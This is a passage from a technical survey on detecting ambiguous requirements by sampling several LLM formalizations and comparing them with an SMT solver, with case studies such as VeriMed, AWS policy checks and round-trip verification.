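Putting too much into C has the opposite effect and hides differences between readings. If an engineer adds "the water surface is flat" to C for the pump rule, the rule's four readings become equivalent, and the solver finds no difference to ask about. In the extreme case, C contradicts itself, so no situation satisfies it, no query has a solution, and the method never flags anything. The engineer should therefore use the solver to check that C is satisfiable before making any comparison.

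### A shared list of variables

If each sample can use its own variables, most comparisons fail for reasons unrelated to the requirement's meaning. Mensfelt and colleagues point out that formalizations of the same sentence may differ in names, structure or level of abstraction. *ABDA-NL* (2026), which describes a tool for exploring arguments, mentions that one run may reuse an existing proposition where another introduces a new one. A solver treats "r" and "recent_emails" as unrelated quantities even if they stand for the same thing, so it will report that "r > 10 implies ask" and "recent_emails > 10 implies ask" differ.

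Hall and Eiers solve this by including the same list of variables in every prompt. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) likewise defines a fixed vocabulary for each domain. The variables' descriptions matter as well as their names. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service that checks chatbot answers against a company's written policies, and its guide, *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, calls variable descriptions the most important factor in translation accuracy. In the guide's example, an employee asks about parental leave after "2 years" with the company. The description "how long the employee has worked" doesn't specify the unit, while a better one specifies complete months and includes the conversion of 2 years to 24 months.

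### How many samples, and at what temperature

The number of samples needed depends on how often the model produces each reading. If it produces the less common of two readings with probability p, the chance that N independent samples include both is 1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N. The table gives this chance in percent.

| Share of the less common reading | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94 | over 99 | over 99 |
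| 20% | 67 | 89 | 99 |
| 10% | 41 | 65 | 88 |
| 1% | 5 | 10 | 18 |

Five samples will usually reveal an ambiguity if the model produces two readings equally often, but they will miss most ambiguities for which it almost always produces the same reading. If the less common reading appears 1 percent of the time, even 20 samples will probably miss it.

More samples also mean more false alarms. If 2 percent of samples contain an error that changes the meaning, such as "≥" instead of ">", the comparison will flag about 10 percent of clear requirements at N = 5 and about 33 percent at N = 20.

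Solver time is rarely the limiting factor. Five samples need at most 10 comparisons and 20 samples need at most 190, with two solver queries per comparison. If a is equivalent to b and b to d, then a is equivalent to d, so each new formula only needs to be compared with one member of each existing group. Five samples that all agree then need four comparisons instead of 10. Every Z3 query that Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett ran finished in under a second, so calling the language model will usually take longer than comparing its formulas.

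Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each next token (a word or part of a word). At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token, so repeated samples are nearly identical and comparing them is of little use. At 1.0 it samples from its probabilities unchanged. Suppose the choice between r and c depends on a single token, and the model gives r a probability of 20 percent. A temperature of 0.5 squares the two probabilities and rescales them, which reduces r's probability to 6 percent and the chance that five samples contain both readings from 67 to 26 percent. A higher temperature also makes mistakes and malformed formulas more likely. Hall and Eiers sampled at 1.0.

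### One model or several

Formalizations sampled from one model share its default readings, so they may agree even when the requirement is ambiguous. Models from different developers are more likely to differ in these readings, though they learn from much of the same text.

The best figures on agreement between models come from hardware design. *NoTB* (Alvanaki, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had four independently trained models write circuit descriptions for tasks from a public benchmark, with five samples per model. A formal tool grouped the circuits it could prove equivalent, and the benchmark's tests decided which were correct. When the largest group contained circuits from all four models, it was correct in 18 of 19 tasks. When it contained circuits from only one model, it was correct in 15 of 36. Agreement across models is therefore good evidence that a translation is correct, at least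 for tasks with a known solution. In the one failure among the 19, all four models agreed on a wrong circuit, and if models agreed in this way on a requirement, comparing their formalizations would reveal no difference to flag.

The AWS service also compares translations from several models, as An, Bayless and colleagues describe in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. Each model translates a chatbot's answer into premises and a conclusion, and a solver counts how many translations support each resulting claim. By default, all three translations must support it. If they don't, the service reports an ambiguous translation and shows two of the versions, with a case where they differ. The solver's test is looser than an equivalence check, because a translation supports a claim if it logically implies the claim without contradicting its premises. A stronger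 translation can therefore support a weaker one.

On a test of 1,689 statements, requiring all three models to agree, rather than relying on a single translation, reduced wrong approvals from 27 to 10. It also reduced correct approvals from 317 to 169, out of 1,131 statements that deserved approval. This trade-off may be acceptable for a guardrail, where a wrong approval can expose the company to a lawsuit. But if each disagreement led to a question, users would receive many questions about statements that a single model had translated well enough.

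### Repeated sampling or one request for distinct readings

A developer can also prompt the model once for all distinct readings of a requirement and a formula for each, perhaps with instructions to vary timing, scope and duration. This may produce readings that the model would almost never generate otherwise. But Yang, Hu and colleagues found that models prompted to judge whether programming task descriptions are ambiguous mostly label them ambiguous. A model prompted for several readings will probably generate them for nearly any sentence, even if some are far-fetched, so the number of groups is weak evidence that the sentence is unclear. Repeated sampling is therefore better for detecting ambiguity, and requesting distinct readings is more useful once a requirement has been flagged.

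### When the solver cannot decide

Hall and Eiers restrict their formulas to true-or-false variables, real numbers and linear arithmetic, with no quantifiers (expressions such as "for every email"). A solver can always reach an answer for formulas of this kind if it has enough time. An answer is no longer guaranteed if the formulas contain quantifiers or multiply whole-number variables together, and the solver may return "unknown" or run out of time.

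An inconclusive equivalence check should not count as disagreement. *FOL-Proof* (2026), which checks translations into first-order logic, gives no verdict in such cases, so a timeout is not mistaken for a difference in meaning. Alvanaki and colleagues merge two groups only with a proof that they are equivalent. This is cautious for their purpose, because a missing proof can only make a group smaller and weaken the evidence for a circuit. In a search for ambiguity, the same rule would produce a false alarm if a missing proof left two equivalent formulas in separate groups.

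It is better to record each pair as different, equivalent or undecided. The formulas differ if either query has a solution, even if the other query returned "unknown". They are equivalent if both queries are unsatisfiable. Otherwise the pair is undecided. Other comparisons can sometimes settle an undecided pair. For example, if a is equivalent to b, and b differs from d, then a differs from d. If undecided pairs remain and no pair is known to differ, the tool should report that it could not complete the comparison, rather than flag or pass the requirement.

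### Semantic entropy

Counting groups treats a split of four to one like a split of three to two. A finer measure is semantic entropy:

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of samples in group k. If all samples are in one group, H is zero. For the three A's and two B's it is

−(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4) ≈ 0.97 bits.

A split of four to one gives 0.72 bits, and five samples that all differ give 2.32 bits.

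Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced the measure for ordinary text in *Semantic Uncertainty*. They asked a language model the same question several times and grouped its answers by meaning before computing the entropy, so that "ten emails" and "10 messages" would count as one answer. They treated two answers as equivalent if each implied the other, but their method for judging this makes some errors. It can match a with b and b with c but not a with c, which leaves no single correct way to form the groups. They found that this caused no noticeable trouble in practice. A solver avoids the problem for every pair of formulas it can decide.

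Entropy from five samples is a rough estimate because it can take only seven different values. It also depends on the model. If a model strongly favors one reading of a requirement, the entropy will be near zero even when users read the requirement in two ways. Entropy also does not indicate which formula to use. Acar and Goldweber (2026) note in *Safe Autoformalization* that choosing the largest group does not guarantee that the formula fits the intended meaning, and they order the formulas by logical strength instead.

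### Choosing the largest group in mathematics

Choosing the largest group makes more sense if the sentence has one correct formalization. *Autoformalizing Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to problems from mathematics competitions. One problem is to multiply 6 by the recurring decimal 0.666…, which gives 4. In four attempts, GPT-4 wrote the decimal as 2/3 twice, as 0.66 once and as 0.6666 once. Only the two versions with 2/3 are correct, and only those two are equivalent to each other.

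Li and colleagues sampled ten formalizations per problem at a temperature of 0.7. At least one of GPT-4's ten was correct far more often than a single attempt, by about 20 to 27 percentage points, so there was much to gain from selecting well. They used automated theorem provers, including Z3 and CVC5, to test for equivalence, and scored each formalization by the size of its group. They compared this with asking GPT-4 to rank its own ten attempts:

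| Method of selection | MATH | miniF2F |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 ranks its own attempts | 37.5% | 32.9% |
| Largest equivalence group | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| Group size combined with back-translation | 45.3% | 43.6% |

The figures give the share of problems for which the top choice was correct. People judged correctness on MATH, while on miniF2F the provers tested each formalization against a reference. The miniF2F test may favor the method, because formulas that provers handle easily are more likely both to join a large group and to pass the test. The gain on MATH, 4.5 points from group size alone, is therefore more reliable.

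Mathematical problems have no shared list of variables, so Li and colleagues must match the variables of one formula with those of another. If each formula has n variables, there are n! ways to match them. When the conclusion is a numerical relation, they avoid searching through these by giving the quantity in question a new name in both formulas and comparing only that quantity. Otherwise they try the few matches in which the variабles' names are most alike.

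Li and colleagues' equivalence test cannot distinguish between formulas that are always true. For example, it treats the correct formalization of the decimal problem as equivalent to "4 = 4". They therefore also translate each formula back into English and compare the result with the original problem, which accounts for the last row of the table. The same problem arises when background facts already guarantee a formalized requirement. If c ≤ r, then "c > 10 implies r > 10" is always true, so the solver would group it with any other formula that is always true. Checking whether C ∧ ¬a has a solution identifies such formulas.

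Selecting the largest group would hide the ambiguity in an unclear requirement. With three A's and two B's, it returns A and discards the evidence of a second reading. The vote shows only which reading the model produces more often, and another model might have returned B. Group sizes can help to choose between a correct translation and a faulty one, but they do not show what the operator meant by "an hour".

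### VeriMed on a dialysis machine

Hall and Eiers tested their system, VeriMed, on 64 safety requirements from a published case study of a hemodialysis machine, which pumps a patient's blood through a filter (the dialyzer) and back. The requirements cover alarms, flow rates, connections and numerical limits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the formulas using a fixed list of 85 variables, and the solver Z3 compared them. For the ambiguity test, Hall and Eiers sampled five formalizations of each requirement.

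VeriMed flagged 12 of the 64 requirements, or 18.8 percent. For each one, it then gave the language model one formula from each group, the number of groups and the entropy, and instructed it to rewrite the requirement as little as possible until new formalizations agreed. After at most five rounds of rewriting, VeriMed flagged none of the 64.

Many of the disagreements were about endpoints. One requirement sets the limit for air in the blood at 0.2 mL when the flow is "in the range of 0 to 200 mL/min", and another sets it at 0.3 mL for the range of 200 to 400. The samples differed on whether each range includes exactly 200 mL/min. This matters if the flow is exactly 200 and the sensor measures 0.25 mL of air, which exceeds one limit but not the other. The rewritten requirements put 200 in the lower range, so the stricter limit applies.

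VeriMed found this only because the samples varied. If every sample had included both endpoints, each requirement would have passed, and together they would have set two different limits at 200 mL/min. VeriMed's consistency check would also have missed the conflict, because it tests only whether some machine state satisfies all the requirements, and any state with a different flow rate avoids the conflict.

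Hall and Eiers also tested how well the solver check detects a change in meaning. They wrote a faulty version of each requirement, for example with a different threshold or the wrong action, and had the model formalize it. The check separated 63 of the 64 faulty versions from the originals, and 249 of 256 in a larger test. Each faulty version has a definite wrong meaning, so these results show that the solver detects differences once they are in the formulas, but not how often an ambiguous sentence leads the model to write different formulas. To measure that, people would have to judge which of the 64 requirements are ambiguous. The paper reports no such judgments, so it is unknown how many of the 12 flags were false alarms and how many ambiguous requirements were not flagged.

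### Figures that do not fit five samples

Several of VeriMed's figures are inconsistent with five samples per requirement. Five samples form 10 pairs, so 64 requirements yield 640 pairs. All samples agree by definition for the 52 requirements without a flag, so at least 520 pairs, or 81 percent, should agree. Hall and Eiers report that only 44.0 percent did.

The paper also reports a mean of 1.59 distinct encodings (equivalence groups) per requirement, or 102 in total. The unflagged requirements account for 52, which leaves 50 for the 12 flagged ones. That is about four each, which is high but possible with five samples. The appendix's counts for the flagged requirements also add up to 50, but they include one requirement with 14 encodings and two with 6 each, and five samples cannot form more than five groups.

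The first measurement probably included more samples than the paper states, at least for some requirements. The reported margin of error around 44.0 percent (41.7 to 46.3 percent) fits about 1,800 pairs, whereas the margin after rewriting fits 640. Fifteen samples for each flagged requirement and five for each of the others would give 1,780 pairs and provide enough samples for 14 encodings. Even then, the listed encodings imply that at least 50 percent of pairs agreed, so the extra samples do not fully explain the 44.0 percent figure.

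The agreement rate and the counts of encodings are best set aside until Hall and Eiers release their data. The 12 flags and the wording of the requirements are more useful because readers can examine that wording for themselves. But if the flagged requirements did receive extra samples, five samples per requirement might have flagged fewer than 12.

### Stable wording and the author's meaning

The drop from 12 flags to none shows that the model can rewrite a requirement until its own formalizations agree. The model chose each new wording without any information about what the requirement's author meant. VeriMed is designed so that the user can edit the final wording, but the paper reports no review of the experiment's rewrites by anyone who knew the machine.

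Some of the rewrites changed the requirement. In the requirement with 14 encodings, a pump originally had to deliver an anticoagulant "at the set rate or set volume". The new version requires "exactly the set rate", omits the set volume, and adds conditions, including that the patient is connected. Deleting half of an unclear phrase makes formalizations agree just as well as clarifying it does. If the machine has a mode that delivers a set volume, an engineer who verifies the machine against the new text will either reject a correct design or leave that mode unchecked.

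Another requirement forbids starting the blood pump once someone has confirmed that the dialyzer is empty. In the rewrite, the pump "cannot be started or kept running", which adds a duty to stop a pump that is already running. The variables probably contributed to this change because they describe only the machine's current state, as Hall and Eiers acknowledge when they discuss requirements about time. Such variables can record that a pump is running more easily than that it has just started.

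### Disputes that the variables hide

A fixed list of variables makes formulas comparable, but it also settles some questions before the model writes any formula. In the email example, the solver finds the two readings because the list contains both r and c, and whoever wrote that list had already noticed that there are two ways to count an hour. A more natural list would contain one variable n, described as "number of emails sent within an hour". All five samples would then be "n > 10 implies ask", so the solver would find them equivalent and the entropy would be zero. The ambiguity would remain in the description of n, which the solver doesn't use, and would be discovered, if at all, when a programmer had to write the code that computes n.

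The same thing can happen with any word that a variable stands for. If the agent sends one message to 15 recipients, r goes up by 1 or by 15 depending on what counts as an email. The variable ask is true once the agent asks the operator, whether or not it waits for an answer before sending more. The one faulty requirement that VeriMed missed was such a case. Hall and Eiers report that its formula was indistinguishable from the original with the variables available.

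An engineer can hide less ambiguity in the variables by choosing more basic ones, such as the time when the agent sent each email. Each formalization then has to define how to count an hour, so the two readings lead to different formulas even if nobody has anticipated them. However, the formulas become longer and often need quantifiers, so the model will make more mistakes and the solver will return "unknown" more often. A precaution that takes less work is to search the variable descriptions, as well as the requirements, for unclear wording.

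## Telling unclear wording from translation errors and shared mistakes

A solver can show whether formulas differ, but not why they differ or agree. There are four cases:

| | Formalizations agree | Formalizations disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Clear wording | Correct translation, or the same mistake in every sample | False alarm: at least one sample contains a translation error |
| Unclear wording | Silent miss: every sample follows the same reading | Justified alarm: the samples follow different readings |

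A false alarm wastes the user's time, and if false alarms are frequent, users may start clicking through the questions without reading them. A silent miss or a mistake that every sample contains is more dangerous, because nothing prompts anyone to look again before the engineer proves that the system meets the wrong formula.

False alarms and missed ambiguities can both be common even if the model translates well. In an invented example, 20 of 100 requirements are ambiguous, the model produces the less common reading of these in 5 percent of samples, and 2 percent of all samples contain a translation error. With five samples per requirement, errors cause about 8 false alarms among the 80 clear requirements, while the less common reading appears for only 4 or 5 of the 20 ambiguous ones. The share of requirements with disagreeing formalizations is therefore a poor estimate of the share that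 are ambiguous. It also depends on how the samples are drawn. For AWS rules, it was 31.2 percent with one sampling method and 86.4 percent with another, though the two methods were applied to different sets of rules.

An engineer can often find the cause of a disagreement by checking whether the original sentence settles the case on which the formulas differ. If the samples differ between "r > 10" and "r ≥ 10", the solver returns a case with exactly 10 emails. The words "more than 10" settle this case, so one of the formulas is wrong. The sentence doesn't settle a case that separates readings A and B, so that disagreement comes from the wording. The disagreement Hall and Eiers found over a blood flow of exactly 200 mL/min also comes from the wording.

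The list of variables can also cause disagreements. When An and colleagues refined a formal version of an airline's refund policy, they typically had to add or revise variables to resolve results marked as ambiguous translations. If the list for the mailbox contained both "emails sent" and "messages sent", sampled translations of a clear sentence could differ even though each is defensible.

### Why samples from one model share their mistakes

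Separate calls to a model do not influence one another, but they tend toward the same readings. If the model produces the less common reading 5 percent of the time, the probability that five samples all miss it is 0.95⁵, or 77 percent. The probability falls to 60 percent with ten samples and 36 percent with 20. Bringing it below 5 percent takes 59 samples.

More samples don't help if the model never produces the second reading. Suppose the second reading makes up 20 percent of samples for every ambiguous requirement. Twenty samples per requirement then reveal 99 percent of the ambiguities. Suppose instead that it makes up 40 percent of samples for half of the requirements and never appears for the other half. The average is still 20 percent, but no number of samples can reveal more than half of the ambiguities.

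Software engineers ran into shared mistakes with N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and the computer runs every version and uses the majority result. This makes software more reliable if the versions rarely fail on the same input. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether versions fail independently, using 27 versions of a missile-defense program that students at two universities wrote separately from the same specification. On a million test inputs, most versions failed rarely and six never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced.

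Language models from different developers also share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. With four options, random errors would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed. Adding a second developer's model is still worthwhile, but it may help less as models improve. The questions had right answers, so the study doesn't measure how often models share a default reading of an ambiguous sentence, but their overlapping training text makes shared readings likely.

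### What a stricter agreement rule gains and loses

Besides a single translation and the agreement of all three models, An and colleagues tested the AWS service with an intermediate rule, the agreement of two out of three:

| Required for approval | Wrong approvals (of 558) | Correct approvals (of 1,131) |
|---|---|---|
| One translation | 27 | 317 |
| Agreement of two out of three | 14 | 191 |
| Agreement of all three | 10 | 169 |

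Compared with using a single translation, requiring two out of three translations to agree avoided 13 wrong approvals but lost 126 correct ones. Requiring all three to agree avoided 4 more wrong approvals and lost another 22 correct ones. The differences in wrong approvals come from very few cases. The 1,689 statements are 563 question-and-answer pairs, each tested three times, so the 10 remaining wrong approvals could come from as few as four pairs.

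Ten is still far more than independent errors would produce. A single translation led to approval in 4.8 percent of the cases that should not have been approved. If three models erred independently at that rate, all three would err on the same statement about once in 9,000 cases, and the test had only 558. One possible cause is that the models misread the text in the same way. Another is an error in the formal version of the policy, which a model wrote and nobody corrected for this test. All three translations rely on that version, so an error in it affects every vote.

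In a separate test on the airline's refund policy, people did correct the formal version, and they found several ambiguities that needed a human decision. Under the policy, a passenger may get a refund if departure is delayed by at least five hours, but it is unclear whether this applies to a passenger who took the delayed flight. The policy also addresses a death before the day of travel but not one on that day. After several person-hours of revision, correct approvals rose from 11 to 20 out of 44, and wrong approvals fell from 2 to none out of 18. About two thirds of the test statements had been used in the revision, so the improvement on new statements may be smaller.

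Having a model rewrite the chatbot's answer worked less well when translations disagreed. Within five rounds, the service approved 83 percent of the answers that had originally contradicted a policy, but only 25 percent of those with an ambiguous translation. An and colleagues found that revising the formal policy worked better for ambiguous translations.

### Round-trip checks

A round-trip check tests a single formalization for errors. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, a model formalizes a rule, translates the formula back into English, and then formalizes that translation. Z3 checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett tested this on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the state's Parks and Wildlife Code, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Depending on the model and the code, between 45 and 66 percent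 of rules passed at first. When a rule failed, the model judged which of the three translation steps had gone wrong and repaired it, up to three times. Repair raised the pass rate to between 78 and 86 percent.

To test whether formulas that pass are faithful, they used a small separate language model to compare each original rule with its back-translation. After repair, this model classified the two texts as unrelated or contradictory for about 15 percent of the rules that passed and 31 percent of those that failed. A failed check is therefore only weak evidence that a formula is unfaithful, and the small model's judgments of legal text are unreliable. For Claude on the traffic rules, the comparison rests on just 3 of 22 failed rules.

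The check can also miss a wrong reading because it doesn't use the original requirement after the first step. Suppose the model formalizes the email requirement as reading B. An accurate back-translation would be "If the agent has sent more than 10 emails since the start of the clock hour, it must ask the operator." Formalizing that sentence gives B again, so the formula passes even if B is wrong. If the back-translation instead repeats the phrase "within an hour", the second formalization might by chance be A, which would expose the ambiguity. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett acknowledge that the check misses errors that affect both formalizations in the same way, such as a condition dropped in the first step.

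A failed check also doesn't show that the first formalization is wrong, since the fault may lie in the back-translation or the second formalization. Claude's diagnoses placed the fault in the first formalization in 25 percent of cases for traffic rules and 32 percent for wildlife rules. When GPT-5.2 diagnosed its own failures, the figures were 83 and 97 percent. They fell to roughly 9 and 16 percent when the prompt no longer told GPT-5.2 to examine the steps in order and stop at the first fault. Repairs of GPT-5.2's translations succeeded more often with Claude's diagnoses, so those were probably better, but the paper reports no independent check of where the faults lay.

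No repair method fixed 26 of the rules. Some needed a term that the fixed vocabulary lacked. Others contained nested "and" and "or" conditions, exceptions, or thresholds that depended on another variable. These are mostly translation problems, so treating every failed rule as ambiguous would mean asking the user many pointless questions.

Comparing the back-translation directly with the original sentence avoids the blind spot. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses this method for AI agent policies written as rules in the logic language Datalog. The model that writes the back-translation receives the formal rule but not the original requirement, so it can't copy a phrase like "within an hour" and has to describe what the rule requires.

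### Comparing clause by clause

A person or program still has to judge whether the back-translation matches the original English. In *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026) first used a general test of whether each text implies the other. They found that this amplified the ambiguity problem and language models were too sensitive to differences in phrasing. Their tool Monty, which formalizes English statements about what Java programs should do, compares clauses instead. A model checks whether the back-translation includes every clause of the original and whether it adds anything, then gives a score from −1 (serious contradiction) to 1 (complete match). Monty repeats this eight times and keeps a formula if its average score is at least 0.6.

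This could help separate translation errors from ambiguity. A formula that drops a condition should score low because one clause of the requirement has no counterpart in the formula. Readings A and B should both score high, since each accounts for every clause of the email requirement. If the remaining formulas still differ once the low-scoring ones are removed, ambiguity is the more likely explanation.

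On 416 statements, 92 percent of Monty's results with Qwen2.5-Coder were correct, compared with 75 percent of the model's first attempts. With GPT-oss, the figures were 93 and 85 percent. Monty improved results less with stronger models. On a subset of 96 statements, 91 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's first attempts were correct, and Monty raised this only to 93 percent. These results also depend on automatically generated program tests and, in a few cases, on a simulated user answer.

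The clause comparison alone is much weaker. Given one correct and one wrong formula chosen at random, it scores the correct one higher about 66 percent of the time (an area under the curve, or AUC, of about 0.66), compared with 50 percent for guessing. Judging the formula directly, without back-translation, achieved 62 percent. In one example from the paper, a formula that crashes when a value is missing received a perfect score because its English description contained all the right clauses. The comparison can remove some faulty formulas, but a disagreement among the rest may still come from an error.

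### Rewording the requirement and measuring uncertainty

Another test is to reword the requirement before formalizing it. If a paraphrase with the same meaning produces different formulas, the model is sensitive to the phrasing. *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (Moore and Shah, 2026) tried this on mathematical statements with GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On one benchmark, when the models were given Claude's paraphrases, the share of first attempts that compiled rose from 37 to 47 percent for Claude but fell from 10 to 7 percent for GPT-4o-mini.

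The wording evidently matters, but these results show little about whether the formulas have the right meaning, since a formula can compile and still be wrong. The models also wrote the paraphrases from the formal statements, so a paraphrase may contain details that the original sentence lacked. Moore and Shah did not test ambiguous statements, which a paraphrase can narrow to one reading. For example, "in any 60-minute period" selects reading A, and the formulas will follow it. If another paraphrase selects reading B, the difference reveals the ambiguity. But a paraphrase can also change the meaning of a clear sentence and cause a false alarm. Sampling several formulas for each paraphrase helps. If they agree within each paraphrase and differ between paraphrases, an engineer should compare the paraphrases with the original before looking for errors in the formulas.

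Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty*, looked for signs of wrong answers in the structure of the formal output. They sampled SMT-LIB programs that models wrote to answer reasoning questions, and counted how often each grammatical construction occurred. High entropy in these counts means that the programs vary in structure. For o3-mini on a set of logic puzzles, this entropy predicted wrong answers with an AUC of 0.93. For Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite on the same set, the AUC was only 0.54. They could obtain token probabilities only for DeepSeek-V3, and the entropy of those probabilities predicted wrong answers with AUCs from 0.52 to 0.70 across four sets of questions.

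The test that gave the 0.93 probably included only one or two wrong answers. For the same test, the paper reports the average error rate as a user accepts more answers, starting with the most certain. If the answers were ranked at random, this average should equal the overall error rate. It was roughly 0.8 percent for measures that ranked the answers about as well as chance, which means around one error in about 100 questions. A trained combination of many measures did well more consistently, with AUCs between 0.76 and 0.99 in four tests, although the 0.99 comes from the same o3-mini test.

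These figures describe wrong answers to questions that have a right answer. Grammatical variety also seems a poor guide to ambiguity. Readings A and B have the same structure and differ in only one variable, so a mixture of the two would hardly raise the entropy. A mixture of "r > 10 implies ask" and "not ask implies r ≤ 10" would raise it, although the two mean the same thing.

### How far people diverge

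People also produce different formalizations of the same text. In an experiment by Shay, Hartzog and colleagues, which Robohub reported on, 52 programmers worked separately to automate speed limit enforcement. Their programs had to issue mock tickets based on the speeds that a car's sensor had recorded during an hour-long commute. The number of tickets ranged from none to one for every reading above the limit. The programmers had to decide whether a minute of speeding is one violation or many, and whether to tolerate a small excess, even though a speed limit seems like a very clear rule. Programs from a group that received a more detailed specification, which lawyers had reviewed, still differed, but by less.

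People with legal training also formalize the same text differently. Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2024) studied how legally trained participants turned parts of the Australian Copyright Act into executable code. According to *ICAIL 2021*, a blog report on a conference where Witt presented such an experiment, three coders' rules were 16 percent similar at first and 38 percent similar after cleaning. These figures are second-hand, and dissimilar rules can still be logically equivalent, since two coders can express the same condition in different terms.

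Witt and colleagues found that checking the code against the programming language's conventions made the coders' rules significantly more similar, which suggests that part of the divergence was technical. The coders still had difficulty with interpretation. When language models write the formalizations, a shared vocabulary and a solver can remove differences in notation, but not the choices that the text leaves open.

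### Words with no settled boundary

For some words, no single answer from the user settles the meaning. One example is "harms" in the rule "The agent must not send an email that harms the recipient." If the formalization uses a single true-or-false variable called "harmful", the solver cannot detect disagreement about what the word means. If the model has to define harm instead, one sample may forbid insults, another anything that could cause a financial loss, and another even a truthful notice of dismissal. If all the samples differ, the semantic entropy is 2.32 bits with five samples and 4.32 bits with 20, so it reflects the number of samples more than the number of readings.

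The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) described this problem in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*. A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly applies to cars, but it is debatable whether it applies to bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Deciding whether it applies to roller skates doesn't settle whether it applies to bicycles. Likewise, if the operator confirms that the agent may send notices of dismissal, the agent still doesn't know whether it may send debt reminders or bad medical news.

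"Reasonable" is easier to formalize when it describes a quantity than when it describes something with no numerical scale, as in "reasonable care". If the agent must ask "within a reasonable time", the operator can choose five minutes, and the formula is complete even if six would have worked just as well.

An engineer can replace "harm" with a list of forbidden content, which makes the rule exact but will leave out some harmful emails. Alternatively, the engineer can keep "harmful" as an undefined variable and have a person or a separate classifier set its value for each email. A proof can then show that the agent never sends an email labeled harmful, but not that the labels are right.

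## Choosing a cautious reading when formalizations disagree

An operator may take hours or days to answer a question, and the agent may have to run in the meantime. The engineer then needs a formula that is acceptable whichever reading the operator meant. Whether one exists depends on how the candidate formulas compare in strength. A formula that is too strong forbids some behavior that the requirement allows, but this is usually less dangerous than a formula that is too weak, which lets the agent break the requirement.

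### Why the most frequent reading may be unsafe

Majority vote takes the formula from the largest group of equivalent formulas. If three of five samples follow reading B (the clock hour) and two follow reading A (the past 60 minutes), it selects B. The agent can then send 20 emails in 20 minutes without asking, even if the operator meant A. The fact that the model produced B more often is no evidence that wrongly choosing B does less harm than wrongly choosing A.

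The method that Li and colleagues use for mathematics also ignores strength. It counts two formalizations as equivalent only if both their premises and their conclusions match, and it treats all mismatches alike. This is reasonable for a competition problem, where a theorem that is slightly too strong is as wrong as one that is slightly too weak, but for a safety requirement the two errors have different consequences.

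Robotics researchers have studied how to act on several candidate formulas without asking. Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, assign each candidate a probability and compare four criteria for choosing a plan:

- Most likely: satisfy the most probable formula.
- Maximum coverage: satisfy as many formulas as possible.
- Minimum regret: add the probabilities of the formulas that the plan satisfies and subtract those of the formulas that it violates, then choose the plan with the highest total.
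- Chance constrained: drop the least likely formulas, up to a fixed total probability, and apply minimum regret to the rest.

In one example, a formula with probability 0.7 requires the robot to reach a goal while avoiding a forbidden state. A second formula, with probability 0.3, also requires the robot to reach a different goal first. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) uses the same probabilities for setting a dinner table, where the best plan is to place the plate, then the bowl, and leave the fork alone. A robot that follows only the more likely formula may skip the plate. Under minimum regret, skipping the plate scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while placing the plate and then the bowl scores 1.

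Minimum regret finds the cautious plan here because the less likely formula implies the more likely one, so a plan that satisfies the first satisfies both. When no plan can satisfy both, it favors the more likely formula, no matter how harmful violating the other would be. It also requires the probability that the operator meant each reading, and the frequencies in a model's samples are a poor substitute for that.

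### Ordering the formulas by strength

Acar and Goldweber replace the vote with an order that a solver can compute. They first distinguish two uses of a formula. An engineer who enforces a formula rejects any system that violates it, so the formula must be sufficient, meaning that everything it allows complies with the requirement. An engineer who relies on a formula assumes it holds while designing or verifying something else, so the formula must be necessary, meaning that the requirement guarantees it. Neither use requires a formula exactly equivalent to the requirement.

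The method has five steps:

1. Sample formalizations and put them into equivalence groups.
2. Have the solver check, for each pair of groups, whether one implies the other. This orders the groups from stronger to weaker, though some pairs may have no order.
3. Start from the strongest groups and move to weaker ones for as long as the additional cases they allow still comply with the requirement. The search ends at the weakest candidates that guarantee the requirement. Joining them with "or" gives φ↓.
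4. Start from the weakest groups and move to stronger ones for as long as the requirement guarantees what they add. The search ends at the strongest candidates that the requirement guarantees. Joining them with "and" gives φ↑.
5. Compute the gap between the two results:

φ↑ ∧ ¬φ↓ ∧ context

The context is whatever is already known about the situation. It includes the background facts C from the solver queries and can also contain statements in ordinary language, such as "the service has to comply with the payment card standard".

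If both searches are correct, every possible situation falls into one of three classes. A situation that satisfies φ↓ complies with the requirement, and one that violates φ↑ breaks it. The remaining situations satisfy the gap formula, and the candidates do not determine whether they comply. If no situation satisfies the gap formula, the context has determined the requirement's meaning.

The solver can compare formulas with each other but not with an English sentence, so a language model has to judge each move in steps 3 and 4. For a move from a stronger formula u to a weaker formula v, the model receives v ∧ ¬u, which describes exactly the cases that v allows and u forbids, and looks for a case that would break the requirement. For a move from v to u, it judges whether the requirement guarantees "v implies u", the part that u adds to v. The program repeats each judgment five times and makes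 the move only if a majority approves.

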